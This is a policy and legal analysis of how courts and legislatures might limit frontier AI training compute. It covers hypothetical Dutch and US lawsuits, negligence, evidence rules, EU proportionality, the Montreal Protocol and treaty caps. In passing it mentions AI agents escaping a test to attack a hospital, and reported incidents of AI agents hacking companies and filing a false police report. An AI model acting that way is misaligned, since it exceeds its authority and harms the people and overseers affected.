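A group of residents could ask a Dutch court to order the state to ban training any model with more than 10^27 operations. Nobody has brought this claim, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle obliges states to act against severe risks to health, and recommends testing whether that duty covers AI in human rights courts, as campaigners have done for climate change.

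Under *Urgenda*, the residents would first have to show a real and immediate risk to people in the Netherlands, and they would have a reasonable chance of doing so. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the Netherlands and other governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The residents could also cite the two international reports and the developers' own warnings. A risk can be "immediate" without being close in time, so the lack of an agreed date for a catastrophe would not defeat the claim. The Dutch state accepted the climate science in *Urgenda*, but it might well dispute a forecast of human extinction. The residents would do better to rely on cyberattacks, which are already happening.

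The residents would then need to show agreement on a number, which is the weakest part of their claim. No expert body has endorsed 10^27 operations as a limit, or any range that contains it. Government practice counts against the residents. The compute thresholds governments have adopted trigger requirements, so a judge looking for common ground would find that governments allow training above those thresholds.

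Time would make this worse. *Urgenda* took four and a half years to get from the first judgment to the last. If algorithms improved sixfold a year over such a period, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^27 operations at the start would fall to

10^27 ÷ 6^4.5 ≈ 3 × 10^23

by the end. The Supreme Court would be confirming a limit about three thousand times too high for its original purpose.

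To overcome this, the residents would need something like the climate conference resolutions, in which governments repeatedly endorsed one range. They would also need research showing that models above the range are much more dangerous than models below it, and a formula for lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve. A risk threshold agreed on by states would serve them better than a compute threshold because it would go out of date more slowly.

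The small Dutch share of frontier AI training is another difficulty. Few companies, if any, train frontier models in the Netherlands, so a ban there might change nothing. The argument that no reduction is negligible would not help, because training runs, unlike emissions, do not add up to a world total, and a developer could train its model in another country. The Netherlands contributes to frontier AI mainly through ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A claim about exports of those machines would concern a much larger Dutch share, though judges tend to leave trade and foreign policy to governments.

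Finally, the Dutch state lost *Urgenda* partly because it had dropped its own stricter target without a scientific reason. It has never set a limit on training compute. It could also argue that it follows the EU's AI Act, and that the Act leaves it little choice. According to its preamble, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows this. EU climate law, by contrast, left the Netherlands free to do more. The residents would be in a stronger position if the government's own advisers had called for a limit and ministers had ignored them.

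Unlike the order in *Urgenda*, an order to ban training above 10^27 operations would dictate the content of a statute, which Dutch judges may not do. The residents could instead ask the state to assess the risk, say how much of it is acceptable and explain its policy. That would resemble the duty to quantify emissions that the European Court of Human Rights imposed on Switzerland, and it would not require agreement on a number.

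### A hypothetical claim against a developer

Now suppose the same residents sue a developer whose head office is in the Netherlands, so the court clearly has jurisdiction. They ask the judges to bar the developer from training any model with more than 10^27 operations.

A court might easily find that frontier AI developers owe a duty of care. The Hague Court of Appeal found that Shell owed one because climate change is dangerous and Shell had long contributed to it. Many frontier developers have publicly warned about their own products, so they would struggle to argue that harm was unforeseeable.

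The claim against Shell failed for lack of a company-specific figure, and the lack of one would be the weakest point here too. No oil company can cause dangerous warming alone, so a court has to divide a world total among companies. But a single AI model might cause a disaster by itself, so a judge could use a limit for one model, much as British nuclear regulators use limits for one plant. The residents would need evidence that regulators or experts accept a particular level of risk per model, and a reliable way to show that models above 10^27 operations exceed it, but neither exists yet.

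In the pending Shell appeal, Milieudefensie's lawyer Roger Cox argues that the appeal judges should have treated the scientists' different figures as a reasonable range and chosen a figure from it, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*. Even if Cox wins, his argument would not help much against an AI developer, because there is no such range for frontier AI.

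The residents could instead rely on a threshold the developer set itself, such as the "Critical" rating in OpenAI's framework, as Hunt tried to do. The appeal judges declined to order Shell to meet its own target for scope 1 and 2 emissions because Shell was likely to meet it anyway. A developer that had just withdrawn a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, could hardly claim that it was likely to keep that promise. It could still argue that a voluntary policy is not a legal standard, and that courts should not punish companies for publishing one.

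The developer would also argue that its rivals would continue. That argument is strong where the danger is misuse, because a criminal who cannot get help from one model may get it from a competitor's a few months later. In that case the order would only delay the harm. The argument is weaker for accidents. If a developer's own agents might escape from a test and attack a hospital, stopping their development removes that particular danger, even though a rival may create another. Evidence that rivals depend on the leader's models and methods would help the residents, because an order against the leader would then slow its rivals too.

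Not all courts accept this defence. According to Milieudefensie, the Paris judges in the TotalEnergies case rejected the company's claim that an obligation would be ineffective (Duurzaam Ondernemen's *'Shell hanteert afleidingsstrategie in cassatie Klimaatzaak'*). But they were requiring a plan rather than an emissions cut, so the precise effect on world emissions is less important.

### Standing in American courts

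In an American federal court, the residents would probably lose for lack of standing before the court considered thresholds. To have standing, a claimant needs a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that a ruling could remedy. A small chance of a catastrophe that threatens everyone equally fits this test badly, as it did in Hunt's case.

This helps explain why the 2026 claimants chose state courts, where federal standing rules do not apply. State attorneys general can sue to enforce consumer law without showing that they were injured themselves. OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back.

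The nonprofits have a harder task. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private claimant must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter the practice it complains about. That might get the nonprofits into court, but they would still have to prove a nuisance. Judges can stop a nuisance before it happens, but usually only if harm is very likely. A 5 per cent chance of extinction at some unknown date would probably not be enough. That may be why the complaint gives so much space to past incidents. These include AI agents hacking companies and filing a false police report, according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

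### Why a damages claim needs no threshold

A person harmed by an AI system can sue for damages without asking the court to limit frontier AI. In a negligence claim, the court decides whether the developer failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. It does not have to decide how capable a model is allowed to be, or how much risk all developers together may create.

American judges often look at what an industry normally does, but custom is not a complete defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, give the example of a tugboat that lost its cargo in a storm. Its owners had not fitted a working radio receiver, and neither had most others, but in 1932 a court held them liable because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. The same judge, Learned Hand, later put the idea into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless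 if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose, using invented figures, that extra monitoring would have cost a developer $20 million and made a $5 billion cyberattack 1 percentage point less likely. The expected saving is $50 million, so the developer should have paid for the monitoring. If one expert puts the reduction at half a point and another at 5 points, the expected saving is $25 million or $250 million. Although these estimates differ tenfold, both exceed the cost of monitoring, so the developer was careless whichever expert is right.

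The formula is less helpful when the precaution is very expensive. If the developer could have prevented the attack only by not releasing the model at all, it would have lost billions in revenue and its customers would have lost a useful product. The result would then depend on the estimates that experts dispute. Negligence law is therefore better at requiring cheap safeguards than at stopping development.

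Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force because a court can use them as evidence of what reasonable developers do. A developer that ignored its own published safety framework would presumably have a particularly weak defense.

Such claims can get past the first stage of a lawsuit. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's case against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, including claims for negligence and a defective product. Her teenage son had killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025) explains that the judge treated the chatbot platform as a product and rejected the defendants' free speech argument. OpenAI still disputes product liability and causation in other cases. In October 2026 it argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the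 company is not liable for a gunman's use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

Damages work badly for the largest harms. No developer could pay for a pandemic, and the prospect of a debt it could never pay may not make it more careful. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A limit is meant to prevent that kind of loss, so it has to apply before anyone can sue for damages.

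### What experts may tell the court

American judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. Some states still follow *Frye v United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court required scientific evidence to rest on methods generally accepted in their field. Federal courts and most states now follow *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1993), under which the judge assesses whether a method is reliable. General acceptance is only one of the factors, which also include whether researchers have tested the method, published it for review and measured its error rate.

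Florida's courts use *Daubert*, and California's apply a version of *Frye* to new scientific techniques, so the pending cases against OpenAI may come under different rules for expert testimony. Neither test requires experts to agree on the conclusion, so a scientist with a minority opinion can testify if the method behind it is sound. The jury then decides whom to believe.

A trial that compares novices with and without an AI model's help would probably pass both tests, because it is an ordinary experiment with a control group and a measurable error. A forecast that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 would be much easier to exclude. Nobody can calculate how often such forecasts are wrong, because the event has never happened. Surveys and Delphi studies are accepted ways to find out what experts think, but a lawyer would object that they don't measure the danger itself.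 The survey of 16 employees that Anthropic relied on would be even easier to exclude.

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited which AI risks an expert could discuss at trial. OpenAI's lawyers had tried to exclude testimony by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which they called "dystopian", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. The judge refused to let Musk's expert talk about extinction. When Musk's lawyer protested that these risks were scientifically accepted, she replied that the witness could "testify to the risks I've found credible", according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. The ruling is weak evidence of how she would treat a case about AI safety, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, which had little to do with extinction.

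### If Congress or an agency set the limit

If Congress prohibited training a model with more than 10^27 operations without a licence, a company could challenge the statute, but courts review most economic laws very leniently. In *FCC v Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could therefore choose 10^27 without explaining why, even if its experts were still arguing about 10^26.

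The company would therefore look for a constitutional right that triggers stricter review. Musk's AI company xAI did this in April 2026, when it sued to block Colorado's law on high-risk AI. It argued that the First Amendment protects developing a model as a form of expression (JURIST, *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, 2026). It also called the law too vague and objected to its effects outside Colorado (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*). On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the law until the court had ruled on xAI's request for an injunction (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

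A compute limit would be easier to defend on two of these points. It applies regardless of what a model is trained to say, and courts tolerate such rules more readily than rules about content. It is also hardly vague, since a company can count operations more easily than it can predict what a jury will consider "reasonable care". The objection about effects outside the state would still apply to a state law, but not to a federal one.

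An agency acting under an older, general statute would find a limit much harder to defend in court. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. Biden's executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report their test results. A judge might accept that the statute lets the government collect information but find that it doesn't authorize banning a training run.

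Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress for a decision of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v EPA* (2022), holding that the EPA could not use a general clause of the Clean Air Act to make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources. A ban on training the most capable models would surely count as a major question. The Court rejected the EPA's plan because the agency lacked authority, not because the justices doubted climate science. Even unanimous agreement among AI experts could not give an agency a power that Congress had withheld.

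If Congress clearly gave an agency this power, the science would matter again, but the agency would not need consensus. Judges would review its reasons, as they did for the fine-particle standard, and they usually defer most to predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge. The agency would still have to address unfavorable evidence. A challenger would cite Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the agency would probably lose if it ignored this. It could answer that the limit was one safeguard among several, or set it lower.

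Much would depend on the statute's wording. If Congress told the agency to prevent "significant risk", the agency might have to show that training at existing levels was already dangerous, the kind of burden that defeated the first benzene limit. If Congress asked for a margin of safety, or wrote the 10^27 threshold into the statute itself, the agency would have far less to prove.

### Proportionality in the European Union

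EU judges would review a compute limit for proportionality. They ask whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. A developer would argue that the limit is unsuitable because compute is a poor guide to danger, and that tests and safeguards would achieve the same aim without a ban. The AI Act would be its best evidence, because EU lawmakers chose to require tests and safeguards, rather than impose a ban, for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

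Those arguments are reasonable, but they would probably fail against a new EU statute. The Court of Justice gives lawmakers wide discretion in technically complex fields and strikes down a choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate.

The EU can even act against scientific advice. In 1998 it banned the antibiotic virginiamycin from animal feed because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although its own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The judges held that the EU could take precautions before the danger was fully proven, but not against a purely hypothetical risk. It could also depart from the committee's opinion, as long as it gave scientific reasons of comparable weight.

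A limit aimed at cyberattacks or biological weapons could meet that test on present evidence, because researchers have documented that AI has been used in attacks and can help novices. A limit justified only by the chance of human extinction would be harder to defend. In either case, the EU's lawyers would have to show that 10^27 was one of several acceptable choices. The Dutch residents, who had no statute to rely on, would have to prove that governments had already agreed on that number.

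## What can legislatures require before experts agree?

A legislature can restrict a technology while experts still disagree about it. In 1987, governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The EU also banned the antibiotic virginiamycin while experts still disagreed about it, and its judges upheld the ban in *Pfizer v Council*.

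### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from refrigerators and spray cans would release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, a far bigger loss than anyone had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine, others changing winds, and a few the solar cycle.

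Two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole to test explanations for it. They agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1999. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the American government, which had wanted cuts of up to 95 per cent, and the European Community, which had wanted much smaller ones. About two weeks later, the scientists on the flights announced measurements that pointed strongly to chlorine as the cause of the hole.

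The Montreal Protocol's negotiators expected to revise its limits. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, after expert panels report to them. If the parties cannot reach consensus on tighter cuts, a large enough majority can adopt them, and the new figures bind every party without new ratification. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought developed countries' deadline forward to 1996.

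The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a good model for adopting a numerical limit without pretending that scientists had determined it, although governments knew more about CFCs then than they know about frontier AI now. Chemists agreed that chlorine destroys ozone, and officials could count the tonnes of CFCs that factories sold.

### An antibiotic and a sceptical committee

The EU had less scientific support when it banned virginiamycin. According to Segnana (2002) in *The Precautionary Principle*, the dispute began when Denmark banned the drug from animal feed. The EU's committee on animal nutrition replied that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It wanted figures on how much antibiotic resistance passes from livestock to people before it would attempt a full risk assessment. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, but the committee said it added nothing new. The Council, where ministers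 of the member states adopt EU laws, banned the drug anyway, as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

In a case about an antibiotic used in animal feed, the EU's Court of First Instance required a risk assessment from independent experts, as thorough as the available evidence allowed, to show that the danger was not purely hypothetical. The Council could cite three studies that linked this use of the drug to resistance in people.

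The Council could also give scientific reasons comparable to the committee's, partly because it relied on much of the committee's analysis but drew a different conclusion. The judges added that the committee's members had no democratic mandate, and that public authorities decide how much risk society should accept.

An EU legislature that wanted to limit frontier AI against the advice of a sceptical panel therefore could not rely on an open letter, however famous its signatories. It would have to explain, with evidence, where the panel had gone wrong, which is demanding but requires much less than expert consensus.

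### Who bears the burden of disagreement?

*Pfizer* allowed the EU to act under uncertainty but did not require it to. The version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration is similarly modest and covers only "cost-effective measures". A stronger version would prohibit an activity until someone shows it is safe.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, applied the stronger version to AI. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supported building it. More than 71,000 people have signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence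 For Now*, cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

A legislature that refuses to act before the science is settled allows frontier AI development until experts broadly agree that it is dangerous.

Suppose a legislature asks 100 experts whether a proposed system would be safe, and counts 80 matching answers as broad consensus. The table shows what happens under each rule, first with the experts' original opinions and then after new evidence has persuaded everyone who was unsure.

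| Panel | Safe | Unsure | Dangerous | Ban until consensus on safety | Allow until consensus on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | 30 | 45 | 25 | Banned | Allowed |
| After reassuring evidence | 75 | 0 | 25 | Banned | Allowed |
| After alarming evidence | 30 | 0 | 70 | Banned | Allowed |

The same experts produce opposite laws under the two rules, and even a large shift in their opinions would change neither law. The 45 who were unsure in effect voted for whichever law was already in place. Under either rule, 21 panel members can block a change, so a company that employed 21 of them might be able to prevent a finding of danger, and 21 committed opponents of AI could keep a ban in place indefinitely.

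A legislature can avoid both vetoes by comparing the two mistakes it might make. If allowing a dangerous system would be *r* times as bad as blocking a safe one, restricting it makes sense when

chance of danger > 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)

If *r* is 50, the legislature should act when the chance exceeds about 2 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction at 3 per cent, which would justify a restriction, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, which would not. (Those forecasts did not concern a particular system, so this is only an illustration.) If *r* is 1,000, the cut-off falls to 0.1 per cent and both figures justify a restriction. If *r* is 10, it rises to 9 per cent and neither does. Legislators who think the stakes are very high, or fairly low, may therefore not need to wait for the forecasters to agree, but they do have to defend their value of *r*, which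 is a political judgement.

### Objections to a ban until consensus

Apart from the veto, the obvious problem with the Statement's test is that scientists may struggle to agree that a system is safe if nobody is allowed to build it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest looking for researchers who have solved problems in alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend) over several years, and for an established consensus that their methods work. Researchers could build much of that record on weaker models. A sceptic could still object that the methods may fail on stronger models, and it is hard to see what evidence would answer that objection.

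A statute would also have to specify who counts as a scientist, how much agreement counts as broad, and who declares that a consensus exists. The Statement leaves these questions open, which is reasonable in a public appeal but would be unworkable in a law.

Delay also does harm. If superintelligence would have brought forward a treatment that saves a million lives a year, each unnecessary year of prohibition means a million lives lost. Scher and colleagues concede that their own proposal forgoes benefits, and they expect a halt might last decades. They would keep existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, which would reduce the loss but not eliminate it. But if legislatures wait for consensus on danger, the harm may be irreversible by the time everyone agrees, a point the *Pfizer* judges made about resistant bacteria.

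The objection about rivals abroad is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Governments have been reluctant to accept even voluntary limits. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a non-binding pledge on military AI, and the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*.

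The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members in the chemicals it controlled, so a country that stayed out risked losing its supplies and export markets. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar restriction for AI, under which countries without certified rules on frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips. That would put pressure on most countries, but less on one that can make good enough chips itself.

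### Five designs

Legislators can act in several ways without settling the whole dispute. Each still requires some expert agreement and leaves some decisions to legislators.

| Design | What experts need to agree on | What legislators have to decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional number with scheduled review | That the quantity roughly tracks danger | The first number and the review date | It goes out of date between reviews |
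| Developer must prove safety | What counts as good evidence | How much risk is acceptable | A strict version amounts to a ban |
| Licensing | How to assess one project at a time | Who needs a licence and who grants it | Officials inherit the disagreement |
| Procedural duties | Which tests are worth running | Who must run them | A developer may go ahead despite bad results |
| Treaty cap on compute | That dangerous models still need a lot of compute | The cap and the conditions for lifting it | Rival powers have to join |

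Before the 2024 Seoul summit, the think tank CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* proposed a provisional threshold of 10^25 operations as the edge of the "unknown frontier", beyond which nobody knew how capable or safe models would be. The threshold would rise once people had come to consider models of that size safe. This is an honest way to present a threshold, since it marks the limit of current knowledge. But a finding that today's models at 10^25 operations are safe would not show that next year's more efficient models are safe at the same number of operations.

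Reviews would have to be frequent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares suggestions ranging from a yearly meeting in Geneva to a revision every couple of months. Montreal's four-year cycle would be far too slow. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, after four years developers would need only about 1/1,300 of the compute (6^4 = 1,296) for the same capability. A legislature could also make the threshold fall automatically each year unless the reviewers find a reason to keep it. A deadlocked review would then no longer leave an old threshold in place.

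Legislatures could require AI developers to prove that their systems are safe. The EU already requires this of pesticide makers, who must supply the studies before their products can go on sale. In *Blaise* (2019), the case that the law article *Fact or Fiction* analyses, the Court of Justice held that this procedure was compatible with the precautionary principle. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, two campaigners for AI regulation, want AI developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Ideally, they would have a developer show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, but they accept that nobody can do this yet and would settle for a broader risk assessment.

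The UK AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A statute that required such a certificate would therefore in effect ban frontier models. A milder statute could require the developer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a level the regulator has set. For now, the developer could argue that the model is too weak to do much harm, which tests can support fairly well. That argument will be harder to make for stronger models, and the regulator still has to choose the risk level.

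The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove danger. A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not prove danger, so he suggests designing tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial with novices, as Scholefield and colleagues explain. Legislators could commission such trials now, whoever ends up bearing the burden of proof.

Belfield describes how licensing could grow out of existing duties. At first, developers would have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit risk assessments, and eventually they would need approval before starting a run, as operators do for rocket launches and some hazardous biological experiments. Regulators could also withhold permission to release a finished model, or demand more tests and safeguards first. A developer that refused to take part would not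 be allowed to accumulate the chips it needs.

Under this system an official decides case by case which models are too dangerous, so the legislature does not have to decide in advance. The official has more information about each model than the legislature would, but still has no agreed measure of danger. The law also needs a test for who must apply. Belfield uses compute, but admits that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have since improved significantly, so the figure he describes as the emerging standard, 10^26 operations, would be a poor test.

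**Procedural duties.** Legislators can require developers to test models, report incidents and let outsiders evaluate the models, without setting any value that a model must not exceed. Experts who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe can still agree that a test is worth running, and its results may narrow their disagreement. These duties also cost little enough that one country can impose them alone. But they don't stop a project by themselves. As with the Norwegian oilfields, the authorities may read a complete and alarming assessment and still approve the project.

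### Capping compute by treaty

Most thresholds in treaty proposals are lower than those in current statutes. Scholefield and colleagues compare four earlier proposals, by Miotti and Wasil, the campaigner Tolga Bilge, the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. The table adds a fifth, by Scher and colleagues.

| Proposal | Oversight begins (operations) | Stricter rule |
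|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Only a multinational consortium may go above 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may go above 10^23, and nobody above 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | States need certification that they enforce international standards |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Test results decide whether development may continue |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Nobody may go above 10^24 |

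The starting points differ by a factor of 10,000. By Belfield's figures, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that used about 2 × 10^21 operations. Each number comes from people who want a treaty, and no expert body has endorsed any of them, so the spread is not a consensus range like the IPCC's.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, give the fullest reasons for a limit of 10^24 operations. They say that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and that setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. When they wrote, models near the frontier were only slightly above 10^24 operations; DeepSeek-R1, for example, had used about 4 × 10^24. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, which would make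 models trained at the limit more capable. These are good reasons for a low cap, but they would support 10^23 about as well. Scher and colleagues themselves expect negotiators to adjust the figure.

The proposed treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A secret group would need a much larger cluster to break the limit in a useful time, and inspectors would be more likely to find it.

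The most controversial part is a ban on research into better algorithms. Without the ban, the limit would soon fail. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, developers could match a model that takes 10^24 operations today with only 10^22 after about 4.2 years, without being monitored. If it fell sixfold each year, this would take about 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that their monitoring could help authoritarian governments. They think uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse on both counts, but this argument will mainly convince people who already expect superintelligence soon.

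Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. Governments might accept this more readily than a fixed cap, but the institutes would have to decide what risk is unacceptable using evidence that experts dispute.

### Red lines and the governments' response

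In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to enforce the agreement. More than 300 prominent figures signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

The organisers give examples of limits, such as never letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but they endorse none in particular and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. That probably helped them gather signatures. It also means the signatories have agreed that limits should exist, but not on any specific limit.

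Governments had not concluded such an agreement by early December 2026. The closest equivalent is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a separate initiative that Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders support it, including those of Germany, Canada and the Netherlands, but not those of the United States or China. They ask companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They also want UN members to explore an institution that would set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

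In that plan, a capability threshold would trigger a meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026).

On 9 November, governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported another text at a meeting convened by French President Emmanuel Macron. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, as Euronews' *UN chief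 urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports. His deadline is almost a year after the one in the Red Lines call.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress on global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The September call gives this some support, since its sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier, but they asked only for procedural duties and a possible institution. Governments also began modestly on ozone. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed them to research and cooperation but did not require cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. British scientists reported the ozone hole two months later, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987.
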